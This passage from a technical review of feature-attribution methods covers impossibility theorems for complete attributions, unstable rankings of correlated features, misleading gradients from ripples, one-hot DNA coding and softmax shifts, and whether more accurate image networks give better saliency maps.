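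*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a pattern that tends to occur when nobody specifies the question a method must answer. Researchers introduce the method with a few simple demonstrations, later experiments cast doubt on it, and then the evaluations conflict, so users can't tell which version suits their task. The dispute over attention weights followed this pattern. Because very different weights can give nearly the same output, Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that altering the weights one example at a time doesn't produce a real alternative model. When they trained whole alternative models, the weights differed less. They accepted that attention weights are not the one true explanation of a prediction, but argued that nobody had shown the weights explain nothing. Part of this disagreement is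 about what an explanation should predict, and more experiments cannot settle that part.

### Functions with the same score and opposite slopes

Attribution scores can satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the change in output from the baseline, and still not predict the effect of small changes in the input. For example, the functions x and 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give x a score of 1 at x = 1 for both functions, because a single feature has to account for the whole change. But at x = 1 the slope of the first function is 1 and the slope of the second is 3 − 4 = −1, so the score alone doesn't show whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output.

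A score of zero can also mislead. The function max(x, 1 − x) equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its score is 0. But near x = 1 it equals x, so the output rises as fast as the input.

Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose a function equals 1 at x = 1 and has a slope of −1 everywhere within 0.1 of that point, so it equals 1.1 at x = 0.9. We can extend it from there to the baseline at x = 0 with a straight line of any slope. If the slope is about 1.22, the function is 0 at the baseline and the score is 1. If the slope is about 5.67, the function is −4 at the baseline and the score is 5. We can combine any behaviour near the input with any score in this way.

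### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this construction into a general result. They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. The user picks an input, a feature and a range around the feature's current value. There are two rival claims about how the output behaves as the feature moves through that range, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the map and chooses between the claims by any rule, which may include tossing a coin.

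Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second claim is true. Both are worst-case values over all networks for which the relevant claim holds. Someone who ignores the map and rejects the first claim 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing like this gives a sum of 1, whatever the percentage. The main theorem is that for any complete and linear method, no rule can achieve a sum greater than 1.

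The proof takes one network that fits the first claim and another that fits the second, then adjusts both away from the input until their maps are identical. Any rule must then treat the two networks alike, so if it does better on one, it does worse on the other by the same amount. Linearity extends the argument to many features. Here it means that when a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

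The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

The result covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, usually with training examples as the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to three tasks:

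- deciding whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature
- deciding whether the network ignores a possibly spurious cue, such as a watermark, or responds to it by at least some set amount
- recourse, which means deciding whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a loan

They also cite an example of this inference from a study of cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But the inference can still fail. If a rule raises the ratio by some amount when added alone and lowers it by the same amount when added after another rule, its Shapley value is zero.

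Complete scores can still be meaningful despite the theorem. Someone explaining why one customer's insurance premium is higher than another's may want exactly these shares of the total difference. But it is a mistake to read a share of the total as a forecast of what a small change would do.

### Plain gradients

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it can distinguish x from 3x − 2x². Bilodeau and colleagues show that it correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail at this however small the changes are, because their scores also depend on what the network does at a distant baseline.

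How small the change must be depends on the network. The paper's proposition is worded as if one range would work for every network, but the range in its proof is chosen after the network. If we fix the range first, a rich class of networks will contain one that is flat at the input and turns upwards halfway to the edge of the range. Its gradient at the input is zero, the same as that of a network that stays flat throughout. So the gradient has no worst-case guarantee for changes of a fixed size either.

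### Does the worst case describe trained networks?

A rule that fails on one network in a million can have the same worst-case performance as random guessing. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often maps mislead people about the networks they actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on this. The first is a calculation for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, a complete method's score has the opposite sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and a = 1, the slope is 1, but the score is −¾ when the baseline values average 0 and their squares average ¾. (The proof requires the average of 0, although the proposition doesn't state it.) Errors can therefore be common even for very simple functions, but Bilodeau and colleagues chose this family by hand.

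The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted which way the output moved and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature.

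SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to chance.

The rule used to read the scores probably explains some of the failures on the question of direction. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the feature's change from the baseline, so a feature below its baseline gets a negative score when the slope is positive. The experiment treated a high score as a reason to raise the feature, which goes wrong even for a linear model. The problem disappears if the baseline is each feature's lowest value, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average. A careful user would first divide the score by the change from the baseline. The theorem still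 holds because it covers every rule for reading the scores.

The image results are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because they concern single pixels, sampled ten at a time, while people usually ask about regions such as a lung or a watermark. The results are a good reason to distrust the scores of individual pixels, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a bright region matters. Gradients failed on the images too, so completeness can't be the whole explanation.

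### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out whether the network responds to a group of features, the user draws random values for those features within the chosen range and checks whether the output changes. This test gives no false positives, and with enough runs it will almost certainly detect a response that exists.

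The search can take many runs. Their example is a watermark of ten pixels. They assume that the output can't change by more than the largest change in any pixel, and they look for a 1% change in output when pixels move by up to 5%. If some combination of pixel values changes the output by 0.01, then combinations within 0.01 of it in every pixel also change the output at least a little. For one pixel, these values cover 0.02 of a range of 0.05, or 40%. For ten pixels, they cover 0.4¹⁰ of the possible combinations, about one in 10,000, so the user needs roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of finding one. For twenty pixels, the same calculation gives about 200 million runs.

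Even more runs are needed if the combination lies in a corner of the range, because only half of each interval then falls inside the range. Ten pixels would then need more than 20 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the runs are chosen.

A guarantee against every combination of values requires that, but most users don't need such a guarantee. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know the effect of one change, the marker swap, and testing it took one extra run per image. A map can help users choose which changes to try first. Morcos and Leavitt similarly write that a method can suggest a hypothesis to test with other methods.

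### Ranking correlated features

People also use attribution scores to rank features, and they often expect the ranking to stay the same when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this can be impossible when features are collinear (strongly correlated).

Suppose two equally noisy thermometers hang in the same room, and two networks predict the temperature from their readings. One network gives the first thermometer a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, while the other reverses these weights. The networks are equally accurate on average, but their attribution maps rank the thermometers in opposite orders.

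Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the network's scores do, stable if it is the same for every acceptable network, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether scores add up. In the example, a complete ranking must put one thermometer first. If it is also stable, it puts the same one first for both networks, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

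This argument is the whole proof, and it works whenever two acceptable networks order a pair of features differently, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They also show why such networks should exist. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping those two inputs in any network produces an equally accurate network with the two scores swapped. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it applies to any attribution method, including gradients. Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer in the proof language Lean.

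Real features are rarely exact duplicates, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset and ranked the features by SHAP scores. Two measures of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and are about equally important, and their order flipped 48% of the time. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. Rankings also varied across small neural networks.

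The theorem doesn't prevent a user from ranking the features of one deployed network by sorting its scores. If the ranking changes after retraining, both maps may still be faithful, each to its own network. The change is a problem when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the disease or gives it to a customer as the reason for a decision. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of rejected loan applicants depended on which of 25 models was used.

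Their remedy is to train many models independently and average each feature's scores. With M models, this divides the variance of the scores by M, so features that really differ in importance settle into a stable order. The averages of twin features move towards each other, and these features should be ranked as tied. The method requires M training runs and can't order the twins. The averaged scores also describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so they can be wrong about the one network in use.

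Caraker and colleagues usually recommend 25 models, but pairs of features with close average scores need more. They estimate that keeping the chance of misordering a pair to at most 5% takes at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the difference between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives about 120 models. They report that the order of this pair still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models and never with 50. However, they had only 50 models in total, so there was only one 50-model average to take, which probably explains why they saw no flips.

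As a first check that takes less computation, they suggest training five models and treating a pair of features as unstable if the average difference in their scores is less than 1.96 times its standard error. They also recommend reporting one total score for a group of correlated features, which is more stable than the order within the group. A user could then ask whether the model depends on the size of the nuclei at all, and test this by changing perimeter and area together.

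## Why a network that predicts well can have misleading gradients

In the thermometer example, networks that predicted equally well had different maps because the data could not separate two correlated inputs. Slopes can also mislead when there is only one input. Training and test accuracy depend only on how the network's outputs compare with the known answers, not on the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the input.

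A function's outputs at two points determine its average slope between them, but they do not determine its slope at any single point, as the example of x and 3x − 2x² showed. A gradient map shows the slope at a single point.

### Ripples

Suppose that y equals x, and that a network has learned

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The network's predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, so it would score almost perfectly on any ordinary test. The true relationship has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the network's slope is 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. This slope is negative at about 47% of inputs, so using its sign to decide whether y rises with x would be little better than tossing a coin.

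Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that keeping the error in a function's outputs small, however small, does not limit the error in its slopes. Adding a ripple ε × sin(mx) to a function changes its value by at most ε but its slope by up to mε, and m can be as large as we like.

At x = π/1000 the network's slope is −9. Raising x by 0.0001 lowers the output by about 0.0009, but raising x by 0.1 increases it by about 0.105. A map that gives x a score of −9 therefore correctly describes how the network responds to a tiny change in x. It doesn't show how y depends on x, and calculating the gradient more precisely would not help, because the gradient is already correct.

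Benign overfitting is one reason to expect something like ripples. If a network fits the random errors in its training answers by bending sharply near each training point and then returning to the trend, it still predicts most new inputs well, because they fall where the function is close to the trend.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mind the spikes* that, in some settings, a function can overfit benignly (fit noise in the training data and still predict well) only if it bends sharply. They study kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, and they keep the number of input features fixed as the amount of data grows. If a function fits part of the noise and is not much less smooth than the smoothest function of its kind through all the training points, its error stays above some fixed level however much data there is. This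 result does not apply to functions made of a smooth signal plus narrow spikes, and Haas and colleagues construct some that fit the noise and still approach the true function as fast as any method can.

Haas and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks that behave like kernel methods. In this setting, such networks do not overfit benignly with ordinary ReLUs, but they can when a tiny, rapid sine wave is added to each ReLU. They trained a two-layer network with these modified ReLUs on noisy data, and it predicted well despite overfitting. When they put the trained weights into a network with ordinary ReLUs, the spikes disappeared and the smooth signal remained.

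This doesn't prove that ordinary image classifiers have many ripples. Their ReLUs have no added sine waves, and their thousands of inputs allow other kinds of benign overfitting. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) credits Bartlett and colleagues with establishing benign overfitting in linear regression, where ripples cannot exist because the slope is the same everywhere. A linear model can fit the noise using directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Suppose one feature only ranges between −0.001 and 0.001 and the model gives it a weight of 10. The feature moves predictions by at most 0.01, just as the ripple does, but its derivative is ten times that of a feature with a weight of 1.

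*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) suggests that benign overfitting is why networks trained on DNA often predict well but have noisy attribution maps. That is plausible, but the noise could have other causes, including the one-hot coding discussed below.

Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, argue that overfitting also brings inputs closer, on average, to the boundary between classes, so a small random change is more likely to flip the prediction. The ripple has a similar effect near x = 0. If a classifier chooses its answer by whether f(x) is above zero, the ripple turns the single crossing at x = 0 into five, all within 0.006 of that point.

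### What averaging does to a ripple

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For the ripple, the exact average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is

1 + 10 × cos(1000x) × exp(−(1000σ)²/2)

Averaging over the noise shrinks the ripple without changing the trend. With σ = 0.001, the last factor is 0.61, so the averaged slope still ranges from about −5 to 7. With σ = 0.003, the factor is 0.011 and the slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11. The change is this abrupt because the ripple repeats every 0.006, and averaging reduces it substantially only when the noise covers a good part of a cycle.

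That result assumes infinitely many copies, and with a limited number, random error remains. Once the noise is wide enough, the slope at a single noisy copy typically differs from 1 by about 7, so the average of 50 copies has a random error of about 1, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

Integrated Gradients also averages, but only along the line from the baseline to the input, and a ripple can run across that line. Consider

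f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs are equal all along the path, so the derivatives are 11 and −10 at every point on it. Integrated Gradients therefore gives scores of (11, −10). They add up to 1, exactly the change in the output, so the completeness check finds nothing wrong. Yet x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.02. SmoothGrad does better here because it adds separate noise to each input.

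However, smoothing makes the map less faithful to the network. At the point where the ripple's slope is −9, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.003 gives 0.89, which is close to the slope of the true relationship but nearly 10 away from the network's slope. Ye and Farnia (2024) study this trade-off in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They measure instability by how much a map can change when one training example is replaced, and infidelity by the distance between the smoothed map and the original. As σ grows, their upper bound on instability falls towards zero, while their upper bound on infidelity rises in proportion to σ. When they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, smoothing made the networks' maps of the same test image more alike but moved them away from the plain gradients.

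Ye and Farnia conclude that someone debugging a wrong prediction needs fidelity, while someone looking for patterns in nature needs stability. The first claim seems right, but the second needs a qualification, because a map can be stable and still wrong. Any network trained on the COVID-19 images would probably have learned to use the laterality markers, and no amount of smoothing would remove a cue that all the networks share. Very heavy smoothing also erases real detail, because it averages over inputs that have little to do with the one being explained.

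### Directions the data never take

Gradients can also be misleading when the training answers contain no noise. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, and the second is zero in every example. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so the second weight never changes. It keeps its random initial value unless training also penalises large weights. If that value is 10 and the first weight is 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is (1, 10). The model can be perfectly accurate on every example it is given, even though its largest derivative is for an input that never varies.

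In many datasets, every input varies but some combination of the inputs stays fixed. This creates the same problem as an input that is always zero, which nobody would include, but it is less obvious.

DNA is a clear case. Networks usually receive each position of a sequence as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. This is one-hot coding. The four numbers always add up to 1, so real sequences never leave the plane on which

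x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1

A network can compute an output for any four numbers, including combinations off this plane. For any constant c, we could add c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to its output without changing its prediction for any real sequence, but this would add c to all four derivatives. The data therefore cannot determine the mean of the four derivatives.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove that shared level. The direction perpendicular to the plane is the unit vector n = (½, ½, ½, ½). The part of the gradient G that points along it is (G · n)n. Since G · n is half the sum of the four derivatives, each entry of (G · n)n is a quarter of the sum, which is their mean. The correction is therefore to subtract the mean:

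corrected score for a letter = its derivative − the mean of the four derivatives

Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T at some position are (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3). Subtracting their mean, 0.6, gives corrected scores of (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3). The correction doesn't change the differences between letters, so the estimated effect of changing an A to a C is still −0.4.

The correction changes how these maps look because they usually show the score of the letter that is present. If that letter is A, its height falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If it is T, the score goes from 0.3 to −0.3, so a letter that seemed to raise the output now seems to lower it. The corrected sign is more useful, because replacing the T with any other letter has a positive estimated effect. If all four derivatives are 0.9, no mutation at that position has any estimated effect, but the uncorrected map still shows a tall letter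 there, which the correction removes.

To find out how common the problem is, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the plane. The correction changes nothing at 0° and removes the whole gradient at 90°. In the example above, the angle is about 70°. In a deep convolutional network trained on artificial sequences, 20–40% of the positions in each map had angles above 30°, 10–20% had angles above 45°, and 5–15% had angles above 60°. Results were similar for networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA.

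Majdandzic and colleagues say that the learned functions still align with the plane to a large extent, but a comparison with chance makes this doubtful. If the four derivatives were independent random draws from the same normal distribution, about 39% of angles would exceed 30°, 18% would exceed 45° and 6% would exceed 60°. The networks' percentages are at best moderately lower at 30° and 45°, and about the same or higher at 60°. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to larger angles, as expected if part of the off-plane slope is left over from before training.

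They tested the correction on artificial sequences in which they knew the position of every motif, a short pattern that proteins recognise. They trained each of four network designs from 50 random starts. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the known answer, whether the maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or expected gradients. It takes one line of code, and they recommend always applying it.

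The correction does not remove all of the arbitrary slope. Majdandzic and colleagues regard the part of the gradient that lies in the plane as supported by data, but real sequences occupy only the corners of the permitted region, where one number is 1 and the others are 0. The data determine how much the output changes between the A corner and the C corner, but not the slope at the A corner. In silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter in turn and reruns the network, avoids both problems because it uses only the corners. It needs three runs for each position, or 600 for a sequence of 200 letters.

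With an all-zero baseline, every point on the Integrated Gradients path except the last is off the plane. A shuffled copy of the sequence is a better baseline in this respect because the whole path stays on the plane, although the points in between are still mixtures of letters that no sequence contains.

### Images and the data manifold

Nobody can write down the equation that photographs satisfy, but real images clearly fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since random pixels almost always look like static. Researchers call this region the data manifold and usually picture it as a thin, curved surface. The directions along the surface at any image form the tangent space at that image. Making a handwritten 3 slightly wider moves the image along the surface, while adding static moves it away from the surface.

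In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) propose that a map makes more sense to people the more of it lies in the tangent space. They measure this share by dividing the length of the part in the tangent space by the length of the whole map. A value of 1 means the map describes only realistic changes.

To know the tangent space exactly, Bordt and colleagues first trained a network to generate handwritten digits from ten numbers. Each image has 1,024 pixels but only ten directions of realistic change, which make up the tangent space. A map's score is the fraction of its length that lies in that space, so a random map would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1. In the shorter workshop version of their paper, they report an average of 0.31 for the plain gradient of an ordinary classifier with test accuracy above 99%. Multiplying the gradient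 by the input raised the average to 0.40. The gradient of an adversarially trained network averaged 0.68.

So the ordinary network's gradient is far from random, but most of it points off the manifold. The share of the gradient's squared length that lies in realistic directions is the square of the score, so it is about 10% at a score of 0.31 and 46% at 0.68.

A network can predict well and still have a low score. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy without its gradients lying along the manifold. The model with the gradient (1, 10) is a small example. All its data lie on the line where the second input is zero, so only the derivative with respect to the first input describes a change that can occur in the data, and the score is 1/√101, or about 0.1. Bordt and colleagues also found that in ordinary training, alignment got worse as the networks fitted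 the labels more closely.

Their user study supports the link between the tangent space and what people find meaningful. When participants saw the two parts of a map separately, they picked the part in the tangent space as more structured in all 580 comparisons. When they compared two different maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the higher score 315 times out of 458. These results concern plausibility. The part of the gradient that points off the manifold looks like noise, but it correctly describes how the network would respond to static. Someone studying how the network handles realistic images can reasonably ignore that part, but it matters to anyone worried about tampering. The part in the tangent space isn't necessarily relevant to the classification either, since many realistic changes to a digit don't affect which digit it is.

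Not all misleading maps are accidents of training, because people can also alter a network's maps deliberately while its predictions stay the same.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The mechanisms so far concern where the data lie and how the network fits them. Classifiers have another kind of freedom, which comes from the softmax and exists at every input. The softmax gives class i the probability

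pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the z's are the logits. If we add the same number g to every logit, the top and the bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by exp(g), which cancels. The number can differ from input to input, so g can be any function of the input. Adding it changes every logit's gradient by the gradient of g and leaves every probability as it was.

For example, a classifier with logits 2x₁ and 0 uses only x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so the map shows x₂ as the more important input, although x₂ still has no effect on any probability. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions.

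The gradient of a single logit correctly describes how that logit responds to small changes in the input, but it doesn't explain the predicted class, which depends on how the logits compare. Srinivas and Fleuret slightly overstate this when they conclude that the gradient is meaningless on its own.

The remedy is to differentiate an output that the shift cannot change. The probability is one, and its logarithm is another. The gradient of the log probability of class c is

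∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ

which subtracts from the class's own logit gradient the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to both terms, and it cancels. The DNA correction has nearly the same form, since it also subtracts an average to remove something that the data cannot determine.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities for this reason. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because probabilities give nearly blank maps when predictions are very confident. They also tried log probabilities, which seldom made a noticeable difference. For a plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two maps are identical after rescaling, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and p is a single number for the whole image. The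 choice can matter for methods that average gradients over several inputs, because p differs from one input to the next. In the example that Lerma and Lucas show, it visibly changed the map only for a method that averages along a path.

Using the logarithm of the predicted probability p does not solve the problem of confident predictions either. With two classes, its gradient still contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

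The difference between two logits avoids both problems. It is unaffected by the shift, and it does not shrink as the network becomes confident. In the example, it is 2x₁ in both versions, with a gradient of (2, 0). It also lets the user ask more specifically why the network favours one class over another. With many classes, the user can compare the predicted class's logit with the runner-up's or with the average of all the logits. A yes-or-no network with a single logit doesn't have the shift problem, because its probability determines the logit.

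Training permits misleading gradients, but it does not follow that training usually produces them. The average of a network's logits has no effect on its predicted probabilities, so one way to check a particular network is to compute the gradient of that average. If this gradient is small compared with the gradient of the predicted class's logit, a map of that logit's gradient will differ little from one computed after subtracting the average.

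Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look as sensible as they do, given this freedom. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that gradients look sensible when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary network reached 78.0% accuracy. A second network, trained with an extra loss term that improved the implicit model, reached 72.2%. A third, trained with a term that made the implicit model worse, reached 74.9%. The third network had the noisiest gradients, although it was more accurate than the second.

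They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and checked how well each network still classified the images. The third network did worst. In a further test, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete from images given to the ordinary network. The second network's gradients picked out unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. An accurate gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, not necessarily how much the network relies on that pixel. Deleting a pixel is a large change, and a smoother network's gradients may predict the effect of large changes better.

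### How much data slopes need

Even without these freedoms, slopes may be harder to learn than outputs. If two measurements taken 0.1 apart each have an error of 0.01, the slope calculated from them can be wrong by as much as 0.2. Moving the measurements closer together makes this maximum slope error larger.

Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, try to measure this cost for neural networks. They define the error of a map as its distance from the map of the optimal classifier, the one with the lowest expected loss on new data among all networks of the given design. They then ask how much larger this error is, on average, for new inputs than for training inputs. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, they prove that the gap is at most of the order of

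c√(log(1/ω)/n) + B × R × log(n) × log(D)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, ω is the probability that the bound fails, c is the largest possible map error, B limits the size of the training inputs, and D is the size of the largest layer. R measures the network's capacity and depends on its weights.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had proved a similar bound for ordinary predictions. The difference is that R contains an extra factor,

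s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_L

where sᵢ limits how much layer i can stretch the distance between two inputs and L is the number of layers. In a network with ten layers that can each double distances, the factor is 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046. Choi and Farnia take this as a sign that reliable maps need more training data than accurate predictions do.

The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because both results are upper bounds and the true gaps may be far below them, by different amounts. The extra factor also isn't always large. It is 10 if each layer leaves distances unchanged, and just under 1 if each layer halves them.

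For SmoothGrad, the extra factor is instead √d/σ, where d is the number of input features. Choi and Farnia conclude that smoothing acts as a form of regularisation, which reduces the gap but also pulls the maps towards a constant. But for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values and σ = 0.5, the factor is about 111. This is much lower than 2,046 but much higher than 10, so whether smoothing improves the bound depends on the network.

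Using the optimal classifier's map as the target is also open to question. The map may not reflect the truth about the world, because the optimal classifier will use any shortcut that also works on new data. There can also be more than one optimal classifier. Adding the same function of the input to every logit of the best network changes its logit map but not its loss. If the architecture can represent the resulting network, both networks are optimal, and the bound does not determine which of their maps is the target.

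In more direct experiments, they divided the training images into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts, trained a network on each part, and compared the networks on the same test images. As the parts became smaller, the networks agreed less in both their predictions and their maps, and the agreement between maps fell faster. This held on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on two collections with 200 or more classes. The result fits the claim that slopes need more data, but agreement between maps was measured by correlating rankings of thousands of pixels, and agreement between predictions by correlating rankings of class probabilities. How fast each falls relative to the other therefore depends partly on how one puts them on a common scale.

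Choi and Farnia also ran a less direct test, in which they used one network to alter an image and measured how much the alteration changed another network's Integrated Gradients map. They reasoned that the map should hardly change if the two networks had similar gradients. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the alteration was only 0.37 even when each network was trained on half of the data, and it fell to 0.28 when each was trained on a sixteenth. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

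They also found that SmoothGrad reduced the distance between the maps of networks trained on separate data. Some of this reduction may occur because smoothing tends to shrink gradients, and two short vectors are close together whichever way they point. A measure that ignores length, such as the cosine of the angle between the maps, would show whether they also point in more similar directions.

The networks that agreed most closely were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on half of the new data. Their Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical. Choi and Farnia attribute this to the larger amount of data, which may be part of the reason. But both networks in each pair started from the same published ImageNet weights, so their maps could also agree because of that shared starting point, including any arbitrary slopes left by pretraining.

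## Whether more accurate networks give better maps

A network can predict well and still have misleading gradients. Even so, accuracy and good maps might usually go together, since a network that has learned to find the bird in a photograph ought to be better at naming it. Researchers have tested this on photographs, medical scans and DNA, with conflicting results.

### Seven networks, birds and trees

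The main evidence that more accurate networks give better maps comes from Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They trained seven image networks to recognise 200 species of bird. Test accuracy ranged from 49.5% for AlexNet to 76.5% for Inception-V3. They made maps with plain gradients, backpropagation (apparently guided), Guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map) and GradientSHAP (a form of expected gradients).

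Each photograph in the bird dataset comes with a box around the bird. Jia and colleagues scored each map by its AUROC against this box. The AUROC here is the chance that a random pixel inside the box has a higher attribution score than a random pixel outside it, so random noise scores about 0.5. Across networks, the correlation between accuracy and average map score was 0.52 for GradientSHAP, 0.56 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.62 for plain gradients and 0.75 for backpropagation.

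They call the relationship strong on the basis of only seven networks. With so few, a correlation must exceed 0.754 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these four does. The correlations also depend almost entirely on AlexNet. Without it, the published scores give correlations of −0.03 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.13 for plain gradients, 0.15 for backpropagation and −0.52 for GradientSHAP. For example, VGG-11 was 10 points more accurate than SqueezeNet, but its plain gradients scored 0.52 and SqueezeNet's scored 0.64.

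The second dataset gives better support. It has 534 photographs, and the task is to decide whether each contains a kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts traced the trees by hand, which gives a tighter standard for judging the maps than a box does. The four correlations were between 0.67 and 0.79, and one was significant at the 5% level. They also depend less on any one network. Leaving out AlexNet gives 0.67 to 0.74, and leaving out DenseNet, the most accurate, gives 0.42 to 0.76. However, the test set had only 108 photographs. AlexNet classified 100 correctly and DenseNet 106, so the least and most accurate networks differed by only six photographs. Most of the maps also scored close to chance, from 0.47 to 0.63.

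Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 passes over the training data, and correlated accuracy with map quality across the 50 intermediate versions. All 56 correlations (seven networks, four methods, two datasets) were positive, from 0.21 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, and versions one pass apart are nearly the same network. They do show that maps tend to move towards the object as a network learns the task.

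Finally, they tried using map quality to help choose among the 50 versions. They trained on a fifth of the tree photographs, kept about 53 for validation and tested on the rest. They then chose versions by a weighted sum of validation accuracy and map score. Using whichever weighting did best on the test data raised test accuracy for six of the seven networks, by 0.25 to 0.88 percentage points, but nobody would know that weighting in advance. With a fixed weight of 80% on accuracy, the average gain was about 0.3 points, and SqueezeNet lost about 0.5. Choosing by map quality alone lowered Inception-V3's accuracy by more than 5 points. So the experts' outlines may help a little when validation data are scarce, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

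### Larger comparisons

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain gradients of 84 networks trained on ImageNet with human maps. The maps came from an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object. Each network's score was the rank correlation between its gradients and the human maps, divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of one half of the players and those of the other half.

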